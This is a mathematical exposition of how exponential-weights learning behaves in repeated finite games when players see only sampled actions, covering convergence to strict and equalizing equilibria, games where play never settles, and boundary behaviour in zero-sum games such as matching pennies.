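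The coordination game has four such maps, one for each row of the table. All four leave every corner where it is, so the distance between two corners never shrinks and the condition fails. The conclusion fails too, because every probability distribution over the corners is stationary, including one that puts all its weight on a single corner.

Constant step sizes don't cause this problem by themselves. Vlatakis Gkaragkounis, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities*, treat noisy gradient methods for min-max problems as Markov chains, whose transition probabilities also stay the same in every round because the step size is constant. They assume that, far from the solution, the gradients push the process back with a strength that grows with the distance. The process then keeps returning to the neighbourhood of the solution, and its distribution converges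 to a unique stationary one. Play never settles at the solution there either, but its long-run statistics are predictable. Exponential weights in matching pennies has no such restoring force, because the two players' first-order terms cancel.

Leaving out the boundary removes the corners, where play can rest, but it doesn't guarantee a unique stationary distribution. Probability can drift towards the boundary for ever, and then the interior may have no stationary distribution.

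One general property, the Feller property, still holds on the whole strategy space. It means that small changes in the current state cause only small changes in the distribution of the next one. More exactly, for every bounded continuous function $g$, the expected value of $g(p^{t+1})$ depends continuously on $p^t$. Bailey and colleagues prove this for two-player zero-sum games, but their argument doesn't use the payoffs. The expected value is a sum over finitely many action profiles, and each term is the probability of a profile times the value of $g$ at the state it leads to. Both factors are continuous, even on the boundary, because the denominator in the update formula is never zero.

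On a closed and bounded space, the Feller property implies that if we average the distribution of play over more and more rounds, every limit of these averages is stationary. The stationary distributions therefore restrict how often play can be in each part of the space in the long run. Bailey and colleagues use this approach for zero-sum games.

The property does not guarantee that where play ends up varies continuously with the starting strategies. Near the corner (A, B) of the coordination game, the one-round distribution is continuous. But if the row player starts by using A for certain and the column player uses it with probability 0.001, play converges to both using A, whereas if the row player starts by using A with probability 0.999 and the column player never uses it, play converges to both using B.

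### A walk on cumulative payoffs

We can also describe play by the players' cumulative payoffs. Bailey and colleagues record, for each action, its total payoff so far minus the total for the player's first action. These differences correspond one-to-one with interior strategies, but in these coordinates the corners and edges of the strategy space are infinitely far away.

In the coordination game, let $N$ be the number of A's minus the number of B's that the column player has drawn, and let $M$ be the same count for the row player. The state $(N,M)$ moves on a grid of whole numbers. Each round, $N$ goes up by one with probability $y$ and down by one otherwise, while $M$ goes up by one with probability $x$ and down by one otherwise. These steps always have the same length, whereas steps in the square of strategies shrink as play nears the boundary.

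Only finitely many payoff records are possible after $t$ rounds, so the walk has countably many states and the theory of countable Markov chains applies. If all payoffs are rational, any bounded region contains only finitely many states, but with payoffs such as 1 and $\sqrt2$ a bounded region can contain infinitely many.

The payoff description also avoids a rounding problem on a computer. At $\eta=0.1$, once a player's preferred action in the coordination game leads by about 370, ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. A program that stored only this probability would put the player on the boundary permanently.

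### A game in which play never settles

The payoff walk gives a short proof that play never converges in the example from D'Andrea and colleagues. The row player there is always indifferent and mixes evenly between top and bottom, while the column player wants to answer top with left and bottom with right. The column player's log-ratio of left to right is its starting value plus $\eta S_t$, where $S_t$, the number of tops minus the number of bottoms so far, is a symmetric random walk.

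Pick a target $n$ steps above the walk's current position and a barrier $m$ steps below it. The walk can't stay between them for ever, because a run of $n+m$ tops would carry it out, and such a run has the same positive chance in every block of $n+m$ rounds. The steps are fair, so the average displacement when the walk first hits the target or the barrier is zero. If $q$ is the probability that it hits the target first, then

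$$qn-(1-q)m=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

Moving the barrier further down brings $q$ as close to 1 as we like, so the walk reaches the target with probability one. By symmetry, it also reaches any target below. The same argument applies from any position, so for every $n$ the walk reaches $+n$, then $-n$, then $+n$ again, and so on forever. The column player's probability of left therefore comes arbitrarily close to both 1 and 0 infinitely often, so it has no limit.

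With $\eta=0.1$ and an even start, the column player first plays one action with probability 0.99 when $S_t$ reaches $\pm 46$, which takes $46^2=2{,}116$ rounds on average. Cutting $\eta$ to 0.01 makes this take a hundred times longer and changes nothing else. At $\eta=0.1$, the chance that the column player's probability of left lies between 0.01 and 0.99 is about 35% after 10,000 rounds and about 4% after a million. The distribution of the column player's strategy therefore converges to an even chance of pure left or pure right, but no single run ever settles. If the column player had started with a 0.8 probability of left, the average probability of left would fall towards 1/2 even as the probability in nearly every run came close to 0 or 1.

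The failure comes from sampling, because with exact feedback left and right both earn 1/2 in every round and neither player moves. It also requires the row player to start at exactly 1/2. If the row player started at 0.51, $S_t$ would drift upwards by 0.02 per round on average, and the column player would converge to left. D'Andrea and colleagues also construct a game, with two actions for one player and three for the other, in which play does not converge from any interior start.

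## Does play settle for good once it gets close to a strict equilibrium?

The two games in which sampled play never converges have no strict equilibrium. Near a strict equilibrium, each time the players play it, they become more likely to play it again. But every other action keeps a positive probability, so someone may still deviate in any later round. Whether play settles depends on how quickly those probabilities shrink.

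### The chance that nobody ever deviates

Suppose both players of the coordination game start with even mixes, use the same η and happen to play A in every round before round $t$. By the log-ratio formula, each player's ratio of A to B is then $e^{\eta t}$, so each plays A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta t})$. They draw independently, so the probability that both play A in every round is

$$\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta t}}\right)^2.$$

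At $\eta=1$, the first five factors are 0.25, 0.534, 0.776, 0.907 and 0.964, and the whole product is about 0.089. At $\eta=0.1$, the players learn so slowly that after ten rounds of A each still plays B with probability 0.27, and the whole product is about $3.6\times10^{-8}$. For small $\eta$, the product is close to $\tfrac12 e^{-\pi^2/(6\eta)}$.

An infinite product of numbers below 1 can be zero. If someone deviated with probability $1/t$ in each round $t \ge 2$, the chance of no deviation up to round $T$ would be $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdots\tfrac{T-1}{T}=1/T$, which goes to zero. As long as no factor is zero, the product is positive exactly when the deviation probabilities have a finite sum. In the coordination game they shrink by a factor of roughly $e^{-\eta}$ per round, so their sum is finite.

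D'Andrea and colleagues do the same calculation for any strict equilibrium $a$ of any finite game. Let $\Delta_i(b)=u_i(a)-u_i(b,a_{-i})$ be what player $i$ loses by deviating alone to action $b$. If play starts at the profile $p$, the probability that the players play $a$ in every round is

$$\ell(p)=\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}\prod_i \frac{1}{1+\sum_{b\ne a_i}\frac{p_i(b)}{p_i(a_i)}\,e^{-\eta_i t\,\Delta_i(b)}}.$$

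Strictness means that every $\Delta_i(b)$ is positive. The terms in the denominators then shrink geometrically, and $\ell(p)$ is positive whenever every player plays their action in $a$ with positive probability.

This is much smaller than the probability of converging to $a$. From even mixes in the coordination game, play ends at both-A half the time at any learning rate, because the two strict equilibria are symmetric and play always ends at one of them. A single B lowers the other player's log-ratio by only $\eta$, and most runs that end at both-A contain many B's early on.

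### Coming close is enough

The probability of playing $a$ forever rises to 1 as play gets close to $a$. In the coordination game with both players equally likely to play A, it takes these values:

| Each player's probability of A | η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.98 |

In general, $\ell$ is continuous on the whole strategy space. If every player gives their part of $a$ a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the ratios $p_i(b)/p_i(a_i)$ are at most $1/\varepsilon$. One geometric series then bounds the late factors for all such profiles, so the finite products converge to $\ell$ uniformly over them. $\ell$ is zero at profiles where some player never plays their part of $a$, and it is small nearby because it can't exceed the probability of playing $a$ in the first round.

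Continuity has a surprisingly strong consequence. Consider three things that may happen in a run:

- Play comes arbitrarily close to $a$.
- Play converges to $a$.
- From some round on, the players play $a$ every time.

The third implies the second, which implies the first. D'Andrea and colleagues prove that the first also implies the third, except on a set of runs with probability zero. Suppose that play comes arbitrarily close to both-A in 60% of runs. Each of these runs has a first round in which both players' probabilities of A are at least 0.999. At $\eta=0.1$, the chance that they play A forever from that round on is at least 0.98, whatever happened before. So at least 98% of 60%, or 58.8%, of all runs end with both playing A forever. Moving the 0.999 threshold closer to 1 raises the 98% as close to 100% as we like, so the first and third events have the same probability.

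So the players don't merely play other actions more and more rarely. They stop after finitely many rounds.

The table also justifies the stopping rule that D'Andrea and colleagues used in their simulations of the coordination game. They stopped each run once the profile was within 0.0001 of a strict equilibrium. At their learning rate of 0.1, the chance that either player would ever deviate after that point is at most about 0.2%.

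Since $\ell$ is close to 1 near $a$, play that starts close enough to a strict equilibrium converges to it with probability as close to 1 as we like. Giannou and colleagues had proved this for a wider family of rules, under learning rates whose squares have a finite sum. For exponential weights, the infinite product gives the same result at any constant learning rate.

### The probability of playing a strict equilibrium goes to 0 or 1

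Let $a$ be a strict equilibrium, and let $p^t(a)$ be the probability that the players play $a$ in round $t$, which is the product of the probabilities they give to their own actions in $a$. D'Andrea and colleagues prove that, with probability one, either the players play $a$ in every round from some point on or $p^t(a)$ goes to zero. This holds for every starting profile, including those far from $a$.

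For any small $\varepsilon>0$, the set of profiles that give $a$ probability at least $\varepsilon$ is closed and bounded. Since $\ell$ is continuous and positive on this set, it has a positive minimum $d$ there. Whenever play is in the set, the players have a chance of at least $d$ of playing $a$ from then on. The strategies form a Markov chain, so the same bound applies on every return, and the probability of $n$ failures is at most $(1-d)^n$. With probability 1, the players therefore either end up playing $a$ forever or leave the set for good. If they don't end up playing $a$ forever, they leave the set for every $\varepsilon$, so $p^t(a)$ goes to zero.

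In the coordination game at $\eta=1$, when both players use A with probability at least 1/2, the probability $\ell$ that both play A forever is at least 0.089, with the minimum at the even mix. The chance that fifty separate visits to this region each end with somebody playing B is therefore less than 1%. At $\eta=0.1$, the same argument allows an average of up to 28 million such visits, so it proves that play settles or leaves the region but gives no useful estimate of how long this takes.

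A game may have several strict equilibria, but the players can end up repeating at most one of them. If they end up repeating one, the probability that they play a strict equilibrium in the next round converges to 1. Otherwise, the probability of each strict equilibrium converges to 0, and since there are finitely many, so does their sum. The probability of playing some strict equilibrium in the next round therefore converges to 0 or 1 with probability one.

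Play therefore also approaches the boundary in every game that has a strict equilibrium. Either play converges to the equilibrium, which is a corner of the strategy space, or the product $p^t(a)$ goes to zero, so in each late round at least one player gives a tiny probability to their action in $a$. That player could change from round to round.

More precisely, if no strict equilibrium takes over, play approaches the set of profiles that give zero probability to all of them. D'Andrea and colleagues illustrate this set with a game in which both players always receive the same payoff:

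| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The strict equilibria are (T, L) and (B, M). A profile puts zero probability on both if the column player always plays R, if the row player always plays T and the column player never plays L, or if the row player always plays B and the column player never plays M. So if play doesn't end at a strict equilibrium, it approaches the union of these three edges of the strategy space.

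Play can end on one of these edges. Suppose the row player starts with an even mix. As long as the column player plays R, the row player earns the same from both actions, so the mix stays even. Against this mix, the column player earns 1.5 on average from L or M and 2 from R, so the probabilities of L and M shrink geometrically in the long run. With positive probability, the column player therefore plays R forever, and each player earns 2 per round instead of 3.

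### A game that can go either way

D'Andrea and colleagues also give an example with a single strict equilibrium, in which the probability of playing it goes to 1 in some runs and to 0 in others:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| 2 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The strict equilibrium is (1, 1), where both players earn 0. If both start with equal probabilities on all three actions and use $\eta=1$, the infinite product gives a probability of about 1.7% that they play (1, 1) in every round.

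The same kind of calculation bounds the probability that neither player ever uses action 1. When the opponent plays 2 or 3, actions 2 and 3 each earn more than action 1, by 2 for the row player and by at least 1 for the column player. So as long as nobody plays action 1, its probability shrinks geometrically for both players. Starting from equal probabilities with $\eta=1$, there is at least a 31% chance that nobody ever plays action 1, and in those runs the probability of (1, 1) goes to zero.

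In the other runs, the players between them play action 1 at least once and another action at least once. By the theorem, these runs also end in one of the two ways, but the two products don't determine how many end in each.

When nobody plays action 1, the game reduces to the earlier one with an indifferent row player, where play never settles if the row player starts with equal weights on the two remaining actions. So from the same starting strategies, play can converge to (1, 1) in one run and never converge in another.

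Play stays within the four profiles that use only actions 2 and 3 for much the same reason that it stays at a strict equilibrium, since any player who alone switches to an action outside this block loses. In *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) prove that, for a broad family of rules that includes constant learning rates, the blocks with this property are exactly the ones that attract nearby play with high probability.

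### Equilibria that are not strict

If an action profile $a$ is not a strict equilibrium, some player has another action $b$ that earns at least as much when the others play their parts of $a$. While everyone plays $a$, the probability of $b$ relative to that player's action in $a$ never falls. The probability of a deviation therefore stays above some fixed $q > 0$, and the chance of playing $a$ for $n$ rounds in a row is at most $(1-q)^n$. So from an interior start, play almost surely never settles on $a$ for good. The function $\ell$ is then zero throughout the interior but 1 at $a$, so it is not continuous and the return argument does not apply.

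Whether play settles for good near a strict equilibrium depends on whether players see what their other actions would have earned. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, study an older rule with a constant learning rate, in which players see only their own payoff. Each player raises the probability of the action they took if it paid more than a fixed aspiration level, and lowers it otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and the aspiration level is 2, each round of mutual cooperation shrinks both players' probabilities of defecting by a fixed factor. The players can therefore cooperate forever, although either would earn 4 by defecting. In some earlier simulations by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, every run locked into cooperation. This puzzled Izquierdo and colleagues, because every outcome keeps a positive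 probability after any finite number of rounds. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, notes that several such rules can converge to profiles that are not equilibria, and that having players occasionally pick an action at random can prevent this.

Under exponential weights, showing that players won't repeat a profile forever doesn't quite rule out convergence to it, because they could keep deviating ever more rarely. In the earlier game, both players get −1 if both play B and 0 otherwise, so both-A is an equilibrium but not a strict one. Each B by one player makes the other less likely to play B, while an A leaves the other's probabilities unchanged. So if one player gets ahead in giving up B, the other has little reason to follow. From even mixes at $\eta=1$, there is a 13% chance that the row player never plays B, in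 which case the column player mixes evenly forever.

D'Andrea and colleagues use a version of the return argument to prove that in this game one player always stops playing B after finitely many rounds, while the other player's probability of playing B converges to a positive number. Play therefore never converges to both players playing A. They leave open whether play in some other game can converge to a pure equilibrium that isn't strict.

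## What can play converge to when actions are sampled?

Players can't repeat a non-strict pure equilibrium forever, but that alone doesn't rule out convergence to one, or to a profile in which some players keep mixing. Sampling rules out many of these limits, because play can't converge to a point that every draw moves it away from, such as the even mix of the coordination game.

### Equilibria that no draw disturbs

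In any Nash equilibrium, the actions that a player uses earn the same on average against the others' mixed strategies. D'Andrea and colleagues single out the equilibria in which they also earn the same in every draw. A profile $p$ is a Nash equilibrium with equalizing payoffs (an equalizing equilibrium, for short) if it is a Nash equilibrium and, for every player $i$, all actions $a$ and $b$ that $i$ uses, and every combination of actions $a_{-i}$ that the others draw with positive probability,

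$$u_i(a,a_{-i})=u_i(b,a_{-i}).$$

These are exactly the Nash equilibria that are rest points of the Markov chain. Every pure equilibrium is one of them, because each player uses only one action, so there are no actions to compare.

Matching pennies has no equalizing equilibrium. Its only equilibrium is the even mix, and heads earns 1 against one of the opponent's actions and −1 against the other. Chicken has two:

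| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Swerve | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The two pure equilibria, in which one player dares and the other swerves, are strict and so equalizing. In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/3. A third of the time, daring earns 2 less than swerving, and the rest of the time it earns 1 more, so the two actions earn the same on average but never in a single round. At $\eta=0.1$, one draw of the opponent's action moves a player's probability of daring from 0.333 to either 0.290 or 0.356. The mixed equilibrium is also the game's only evolutionarily stable strategy, which is the usual prediction in biology for a single large population whose members play one another.

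Some games have a continuum of equalizing equilibria. In the common-payoff game with columns L, M and R, every profile in which the column player always plays R and the row player plays T with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 is an equilibrium. These equilibria are equalizing because the row player earns 2 from both actions against R. In the game where the column player's log-ratio follows a random walk, the profiles in which both players mix evenly are equilibria but not equalizing, since the column player earns 1 or 0 depending on the draw.

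Every equalizing equilibrium lies on the boundary, except in games where no player's action ever affects that player's own payoff. In those games, exponential weights never changes any strategy.

### Why every limit is of this kind

D'Andrea and colleagues prove that, from any interior start, play has zero probability of converging to a profile that is not an equalizing equilibrium. The theorem covers every finite game, and each player may have a different learning rate.

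Suppose that in some run $p^t$ converges to $p$. The long-run frequency of any action profile matches the average probability of drawing it, so with probability one the frequencies converge to the probabilities under $p$. Now take an action $a$ with $p_i(a)>0$ and any other action $b$ of the same player. By the log-ratio formula,

$$\frac1t\ln\frac{p_i^t(b)}{p_i^t(a)}=\frac1t\ln\frac{p_i^0(b)}{p_i^0(a)}+\frac{\eta_i}{t}\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\big[u_i(b,a_{-i}^k)-u_i(a,a_{-i}^k)\big]\;\longrightarrow\;\eta_i\big[u_i(b,p_{-i})-u_i(a,p_{-i})\big].$$

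If $b$ earned more than $a$ against $p_{-i}$, the limit would be positive and the ratio of $b$'s probability to $a$'s would grow exponentially. But that ratio stays bounded because $a$'s probability converges to a positive number. So no action earns more against $p_{-i}$ than an action player $i$ uses in the limit, and $p$ is a Nash equilibrium.

It remains to show that the payoffs are equalizing. Let $a$ and $b$ both have positive probability in the limit. Their log-ratio then converges, so its change from one round to the next must go to zero. That change is

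$$\eta_i\big[u_i(a,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(b,a_{-i}^t)\big].$$

Any combination of actions that the others use in the limit appears in a positive share of rounds, and therefore infinitely often. Each time it appears, the log-ratio changes by the same amount. Since the log-ratio's changes must go to zero, this amount must be zero, so $a$ and $b$ earn the same against that combination.

The size of $\eta$ doesn't matter. Even at $\eta=0.001$, each draw in the coordination game still moves a player near the even mix by 0.00025 in probability.

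Play also cannot stay near such an equilibrium forever. Suppose that $\eta=0.1$ and both players of the coordination game have probabilities of A between 0.4 and 0.6. To stay in this region, each player's log-ratio must remain within an interval of width 0.81, but nine identical draws in a row by the opponent shift it by 0.9. In any block of nine rounds that begins in the region, the opponent draws nine A's in a row, or play leaves the region sooner, with probability at least $0.4^9$, or about one in 3,800. Play therefore leaves the region with probability one, after at most about 34,000 rounds on average.

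The first half of the proof also works with exact feedback, where limits from the interior are Nash equilibria too. The second half needs both sampling and a learning rate that doesn't shrink. With exact feedback, the change in the log-ratio is a difference between average payoffs, which goes to zero as play nears an equilibrium. If $\eta$ falls to zero, the same draw moves the log-ratio less each time it recurs. The log-ratio can then converge even though the two actions earn different payoffs on that draw, so the argument no longer rules out any limits.

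### Which equilibria are left

If no player gets the same payoff from two different action profiles, the equalizing equilibria are exactly the strict ones. A player who mixes in an equalizing equilibrium must have two actions that give the same payoff against the same sampled actions of the other players. Without ties, every equalizing equilibrium is therefore pure, and a pure equilibrium without ties is strict. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution have no ties with probability one, so in generic games play can converge only to strict equilibria.

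Many games have no pure equilibrium. In a random game with two players and two actions each, the players' preferences between their actions form one of sixteen equally likely patterns, and in two of these the best replies cycle, as in matching pennies. So play never converges in one in eight of these games. As the number of actions grows, the share of random two-player games without a pure equilibrium approaches $1/e$, about 37%.

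Ties are common in games with some structure, though. A losing bid in an ordinary auction pays zero whatever its size, so a bidder who is certain to lose can mix over low bids, and no draw will change the mix.

Sampling also prevents play from converging to the mixed equilibria that it can reach under exact feedback. Two identical players of Chicken who react to each other's exact probabilities converge to the 1/3 mix if $\eta$ is below 8/3, by the theorem on symmetric two-action games. If they react to sampled actions instead, they converge to it with probability zero.

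Giannou and colleagues had already found mixed equilibria to be unstable, in a weaker sense but for many more learning rules, including some with bandit feedback. They call an equilibrium stochastically asymptotically stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it, with probability as near to 1 as one likes. In generic games, no mixed equilibrium has this property, whatever the learning rate. They prove this by considering a single update. For some draw of actions, two of a player's actions have different payoffs, so with a fixed positive probability the update moves play by at least a fixed distance, which takes it out of any smaller neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

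That result still allows play to return and converge in, say, half of all runs. D'Andrea and colleagues rule this out for exponential weights with constant rates, showing that from any interior start, play converges with probability zero to an equilibrium that isn't equalizing.

In the continuous-time model of Cauvin and colleagues, play can converge only to pure equilibria. Exponential weights with sampled actions can also converge to a profile where a player still mixes, because the noise has a different source. In the simplest version of the continuous-time model, each action's payoff has its own random shocks, so one action can build up a higher total payoff than another even when their expected payoffs are equal. With sampled actions, the only noise is in the opponents' draws, which don't change a player's mix if the player's actions earn the same as each other against every draw.

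### Weakly stable equilibria

An older condition, weak stability, is similar to this one. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, proved that when players run exponential weights with small constant learning rates and some added noise, the distribution of play in every congestion game converges to the set of equilibria they call weakly stable.

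A mixed equilibrium is weakly stable if, when one mixing player is fixed to any action they use and everyone else keeps mixing, every other mixing player remains indifferent between the actions they use. An equalizing equilibrium requires this indifference when *all* the other players are fixed to actions they use. Every equalizing equilibrium is therefore weakly stable, and the two conditions are equivalent in two-player games because each player has only one opponent.

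With three players, a weakly stable equilibrium need not be equalizing. D'Andrea and colleagues use a parity game, in which each player picks 0 or 1 and everyone earns 1 if the sum is even and 0 if it is odd. Suppose all three mix evenly. If we fix one player's action, each of the other two still faces an opponent who mixes evenly, so both of their actions earn 1/2 and the equilibrium is weakly stable. If we fix two players' actions, the third earns 1 from one action and 0 from the other, so the equilibrium is not equalizing.

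Under exact feedback, a player's advantage from choosing 0 is $m_jm_k$, where $m_j$ and $m_k$ are the other two players' probabilities of 0 minus their probabilities of 1. This product is tiny near the even mix, and it stays zero if only one opponent moves away from the even mix. If all three players start with probability 0.4 of choosing 0, the advantage is 0.04 and they move slowly towards the even mix, reaching about 0.491 after 1,000 rounds at $\eta=0.1$. With sampled actions, the log-ratio of a player's two probabilities changes by the same 0.004 per round on average at that starting point, but each draw moves it by 0.1 in one direction or the other, so play never converges to the even mix.

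Such differences disappear in typical congestion games. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the costs on each road are random and independent, every weakly stable equilibrium is pure with probability one.

Even without sampling, most mixed equilibria of potential games attract few starting points. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014), by Panageas and Piliouras, studies the replicator equation in congestion games with linear costs and in networks of coordination games. Every path converges to a single point, and from all starting points outside a set of zero volume, that point is a weakly stable equilibrium. A continuum of unstable equilibria is harder to rule out because each one attracts a set of zero volume, but uncountably many such sets could together have positive volume. The proof covers the continuum with finitely many neighbourhoods,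 each of which traps only a set of zero volume. In two-player games of this kind, exact feedback in the small-step limit therefore already leads to equalizing equilibria from almost every starting point, and sampling removes the exceptions.

### Equalizing equilibria that play never reaches

The existence of an equalizing equilibrium doesn't guarantee convergence. The random-walk example already shows this, but only when the row player starts at exactly 1/2. D'Andrea and colleagues found a game in which play fails to converge from every interior start:

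| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the game's equalizing equilibria, the column player plays L with probability 1 and the row player plays B with probability at least 1/2. The row player then earns 1 from either action, and the column player can't do better than L.

L and R both give the column player 0 against T and 1 against B, so by the log-ratio formula the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If the column player starts with equal weights, L and R always have equal probability, so the probability of L can't approach 1. Play therefore can't converge to an equalizing equilibrium, and by the theorem it can't converge to anything else.

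Instead, the players chase each other, much as in matching pennies. When the column player draws M, the row player shifts towards B. That makes L and R more attractive to the column player, and every R then shifts the row player back towards T, against which M does best. Without R, play would settle, because each M would still shift the row player towards B and no action would shift it back. Once B had a probability above 1/2, M would tend to become less likely relative to L, and the column player would eventually stop drawing it.

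In another of their examples, play always converges, but one of the two equalizing equilibria is never the limit:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibria are (T, L) and (B, R), so (T, L) is isolated. B never earns less than T, and R never earns less than L. Each time the column player draws R, the ratio of the row player's probability of B to that of T grows by a factor of $e^{\eta}$, and this ratio never shrinks. The column player's ratio of R to L grows in the same way each time the row player draws B. The probability of R therefore never falls below its starting value, so the column player draws R infinitely often and the row player's probability of T goes to zero. By the same argument, the column player's probability of L goes to zero, so play converges to (B, R) from every interior start.

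Play can take a long time to converge. If both players start with probability 0.999 on T and L and use $\eta=0.1$, they stay near (T, L) for roughly ten thousand rounds. Someone who watched only the first thousand rounds would probably conclude, wrongly, that play had converged.

### Can a pure equilibrium that isn't strict be a limit?

In the game where both players get −1 if both play B and 0 otherwise, every equilibrium is equalizing, but the only limits are those where one player is certain to play A while the other mixes. If both players start with equal probabilities on A and B and $\eta=1$, the mixing player's final probability of B is $1/(1+e^n)$, where $n$ is the total number of times the other player draws B, so it can be 0.5, 0.27, 0.12 and so on. Every point on these two edges of the square, except the corners, is the limit with positive probability from some starting point.

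Each player's probability of B falls only when the other draws B, so play can converge to both-A only if both players draw B infinitely often. But if they start from even mixes at $\eta=1$, then in every round whichever player has the lower probability of B has at least a 13% chance of never drawing it again. With probability 1, one of them therefore eventually stops drawing B, and play does not converge to both-A.

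The limits in this game are the equalizing equilibria with maximal support, meaning that no other equalizing equilibrium uses all the same actions and at least one more. D'Andrea and colleagues ask whether limits have maximal support in every game, as they do in all the paper's other examples. Maximal support isn't enough to make an equalizing equilibrium a limit, since (T, L) in the last table has maximal support and is never reached.

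A special case is whether play can converge to a pure equilibrium that isn't strict. In such an equilibrium, some player has another action that does equally well, and the probability of that action can go to zero only if the other players deviate infinitely often, each of them more and more rarely. In the game with the −1, one player's deviations always stop. It is unknown whether they could continue forever in some larger game.

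## What happens in zero-sum games when players see only sampled actions?

Two players of matching pennies who start at the equilibrium stay there under exact feedback, but they leave it after one round if each updates on the action the other draws. Heads and tails differ in payoff by 2 against either action, so at $\eta=0.1$ each player's log-ratio of heads to tails goes from 0 to either 0.2 or −0.2, and the probability of heads becomes about 0.55 or 0.45. For every pair of draws, each player's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the even mix rises from zero to $\ln\cosh(0.1)\approx0.005$.

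The next round can undo this. If both draw heads and then both draw tails, the two log-ratios return to zero. Whatever the first draws are, the chance that the second round cancels them is 0.2475. On average, though, the summed divergence keeps rising. The first-order terms cancel on average, as they do exactly under exact feedback, and for small $\eta$ the average rise per round is about

$$2\eta^2\big[x(1-x)+y(1-y)\big],$$

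where $x$ and $y$ are the players' probabilities of heads. Under exact feedback, the first term has an extra factor $(2y-1)^2$ and the second an extra factor $(2x-1)^2$, so the push is weak near the equilibrium. At (0.6, 0.5) with $\eta=0.1$, the divergence rises by about 0.0002 in a round with exact feedback and by 0.0098 with sampled actions.

A learning rate that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ would not make play converge to the equilibrium either. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, explain this by supposing that one player already plays the equilibrium strategy in every round. In matching pennies, the opponent's cumulative payoff difference is then a random walk, whose typical size after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\sqrt t$. Multiplying it by a rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ gives the log-ratio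 of the opponent's two action probabilities. The typical size of this log-ratio neither grows nor shrinks to zero, so the opponent's strategy keeps fluctuating. Their theorem covers every two-player game with two actions each whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, and a broad class of rules whose regret grows no faster than $\sqrt t$. It also covers optimistic variants, which can converge under exact feedback.

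### Infinite expected return times

Bailey and colleagues analyze constant rates in zero-sum games that have a fully mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities. They first show that the walk on cumulative payoffs is irreducible, meaning that it can get from any state it can reach to any other. They prove this by showing how to undo any round. If every equilibrium probability is a multiple of $1/b$, then $b$ rounds in which each player uses each action in its equilibrium proportion leave all payoff differences unchanged, so $b-1$ suitable rounds cancel any given round. This takes one round in matching pennies and two in rock-paper-scissors. For example, if both players have drawn rock, a round in which both draw paper and another in which both draw scissors cancel it.

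They then prove that once play has left a closed region in the interior, the expected time until it returns is infinite. Suppose play is at a point with a higher divergence than any point in the region. The divergence never falls on average, and each round changes it by a bounded amount. If the expected return time were finite, the average divergence on returning would therefore be at least as high as at the outside point. This is impossible because every point in the region has a lower divergence.

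In an irreducible chain, the long-run share of time spent in a state is one divided by the expected time between visits. Here that expected time is infinite, so the share is zero for every state. If the payoffs are rational, a closed interior region contains only finitely many states of the walk, so the share of rounds that play spends there goes to zero with probability one.

A process can have an infinite expected return time and still return with probability one, as a symmetric random walk does to zero. The theorem therefore allows play to revisit the neighbourhood of the equilibrium forever, at longer and longer intervals, so D'Andrea and colleagues call the result "a weak form of convergence to the boundary".

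The result is stronger for almost all two-player zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is on the boundary. If the learning rates are small enough, play converges to the boundary with probability one. The regret bound keeps the averaged strategies close to the equilibrium. Against the equilibrium, some action it doesn't use earns strictly less than the actions it does use, so that action's log-ratio falls without bound.

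### Matching pennies leaves the interior for good

For matching pennies, a short calculation shows that play does approach the boundary in almost every run. Let both players use the same $\eta$, and let $f=\sqrt{x(1-x)\,y(1-y)}$, which is 1/4 at the equilibrium and zero on the boundary. Averaging over the four possible draws gives

$$\mathbb E[f_{t+1}] = f_t\left(1-\frac{16\,\tau^2\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y)}{\big(1-\tau^2(2x-1)^2\big)\big(1-\tau^2(2y-1)^2\big)}\right),\qquad \tau=\tanh\eta.$$

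The bracket is below 1 everywhere in the interior, so $f$ is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value never exceeds its current one. A supermartingale that can't go below zero converges with probability one. The limit can't be positive, because play would then have to stay forever in a finite set of states of the walk, and from any state in that set, a long enough run of heads by one player leads out of it. So $f$ goes to zero for every $\eta$, which means that in every late round at least one player plays one action with probability near 1.

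The same property implies that, from any state, the chance of ever returning to the equilibrium is at most $4f$. If both players show heads with probability 0.99, that chance is below 4%.

Play still does not converge in matching pennies, because the game has no equalizing equilibrium. At every corner of the square of strategy profiles, one player would gain by switching actions, so play keeps going around the square.

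### Near a corner in almost every round

Bailey and colleagues also identify where on the boundary play spends its time. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games where all payoffs are distinct and learning rates are small enough, a distribution over strategy profiles is stationary exactly when it puts all its weight on pure profiles. They note that the payoffs only need to be distinct within each row and each column, so the result covers matching pennies.

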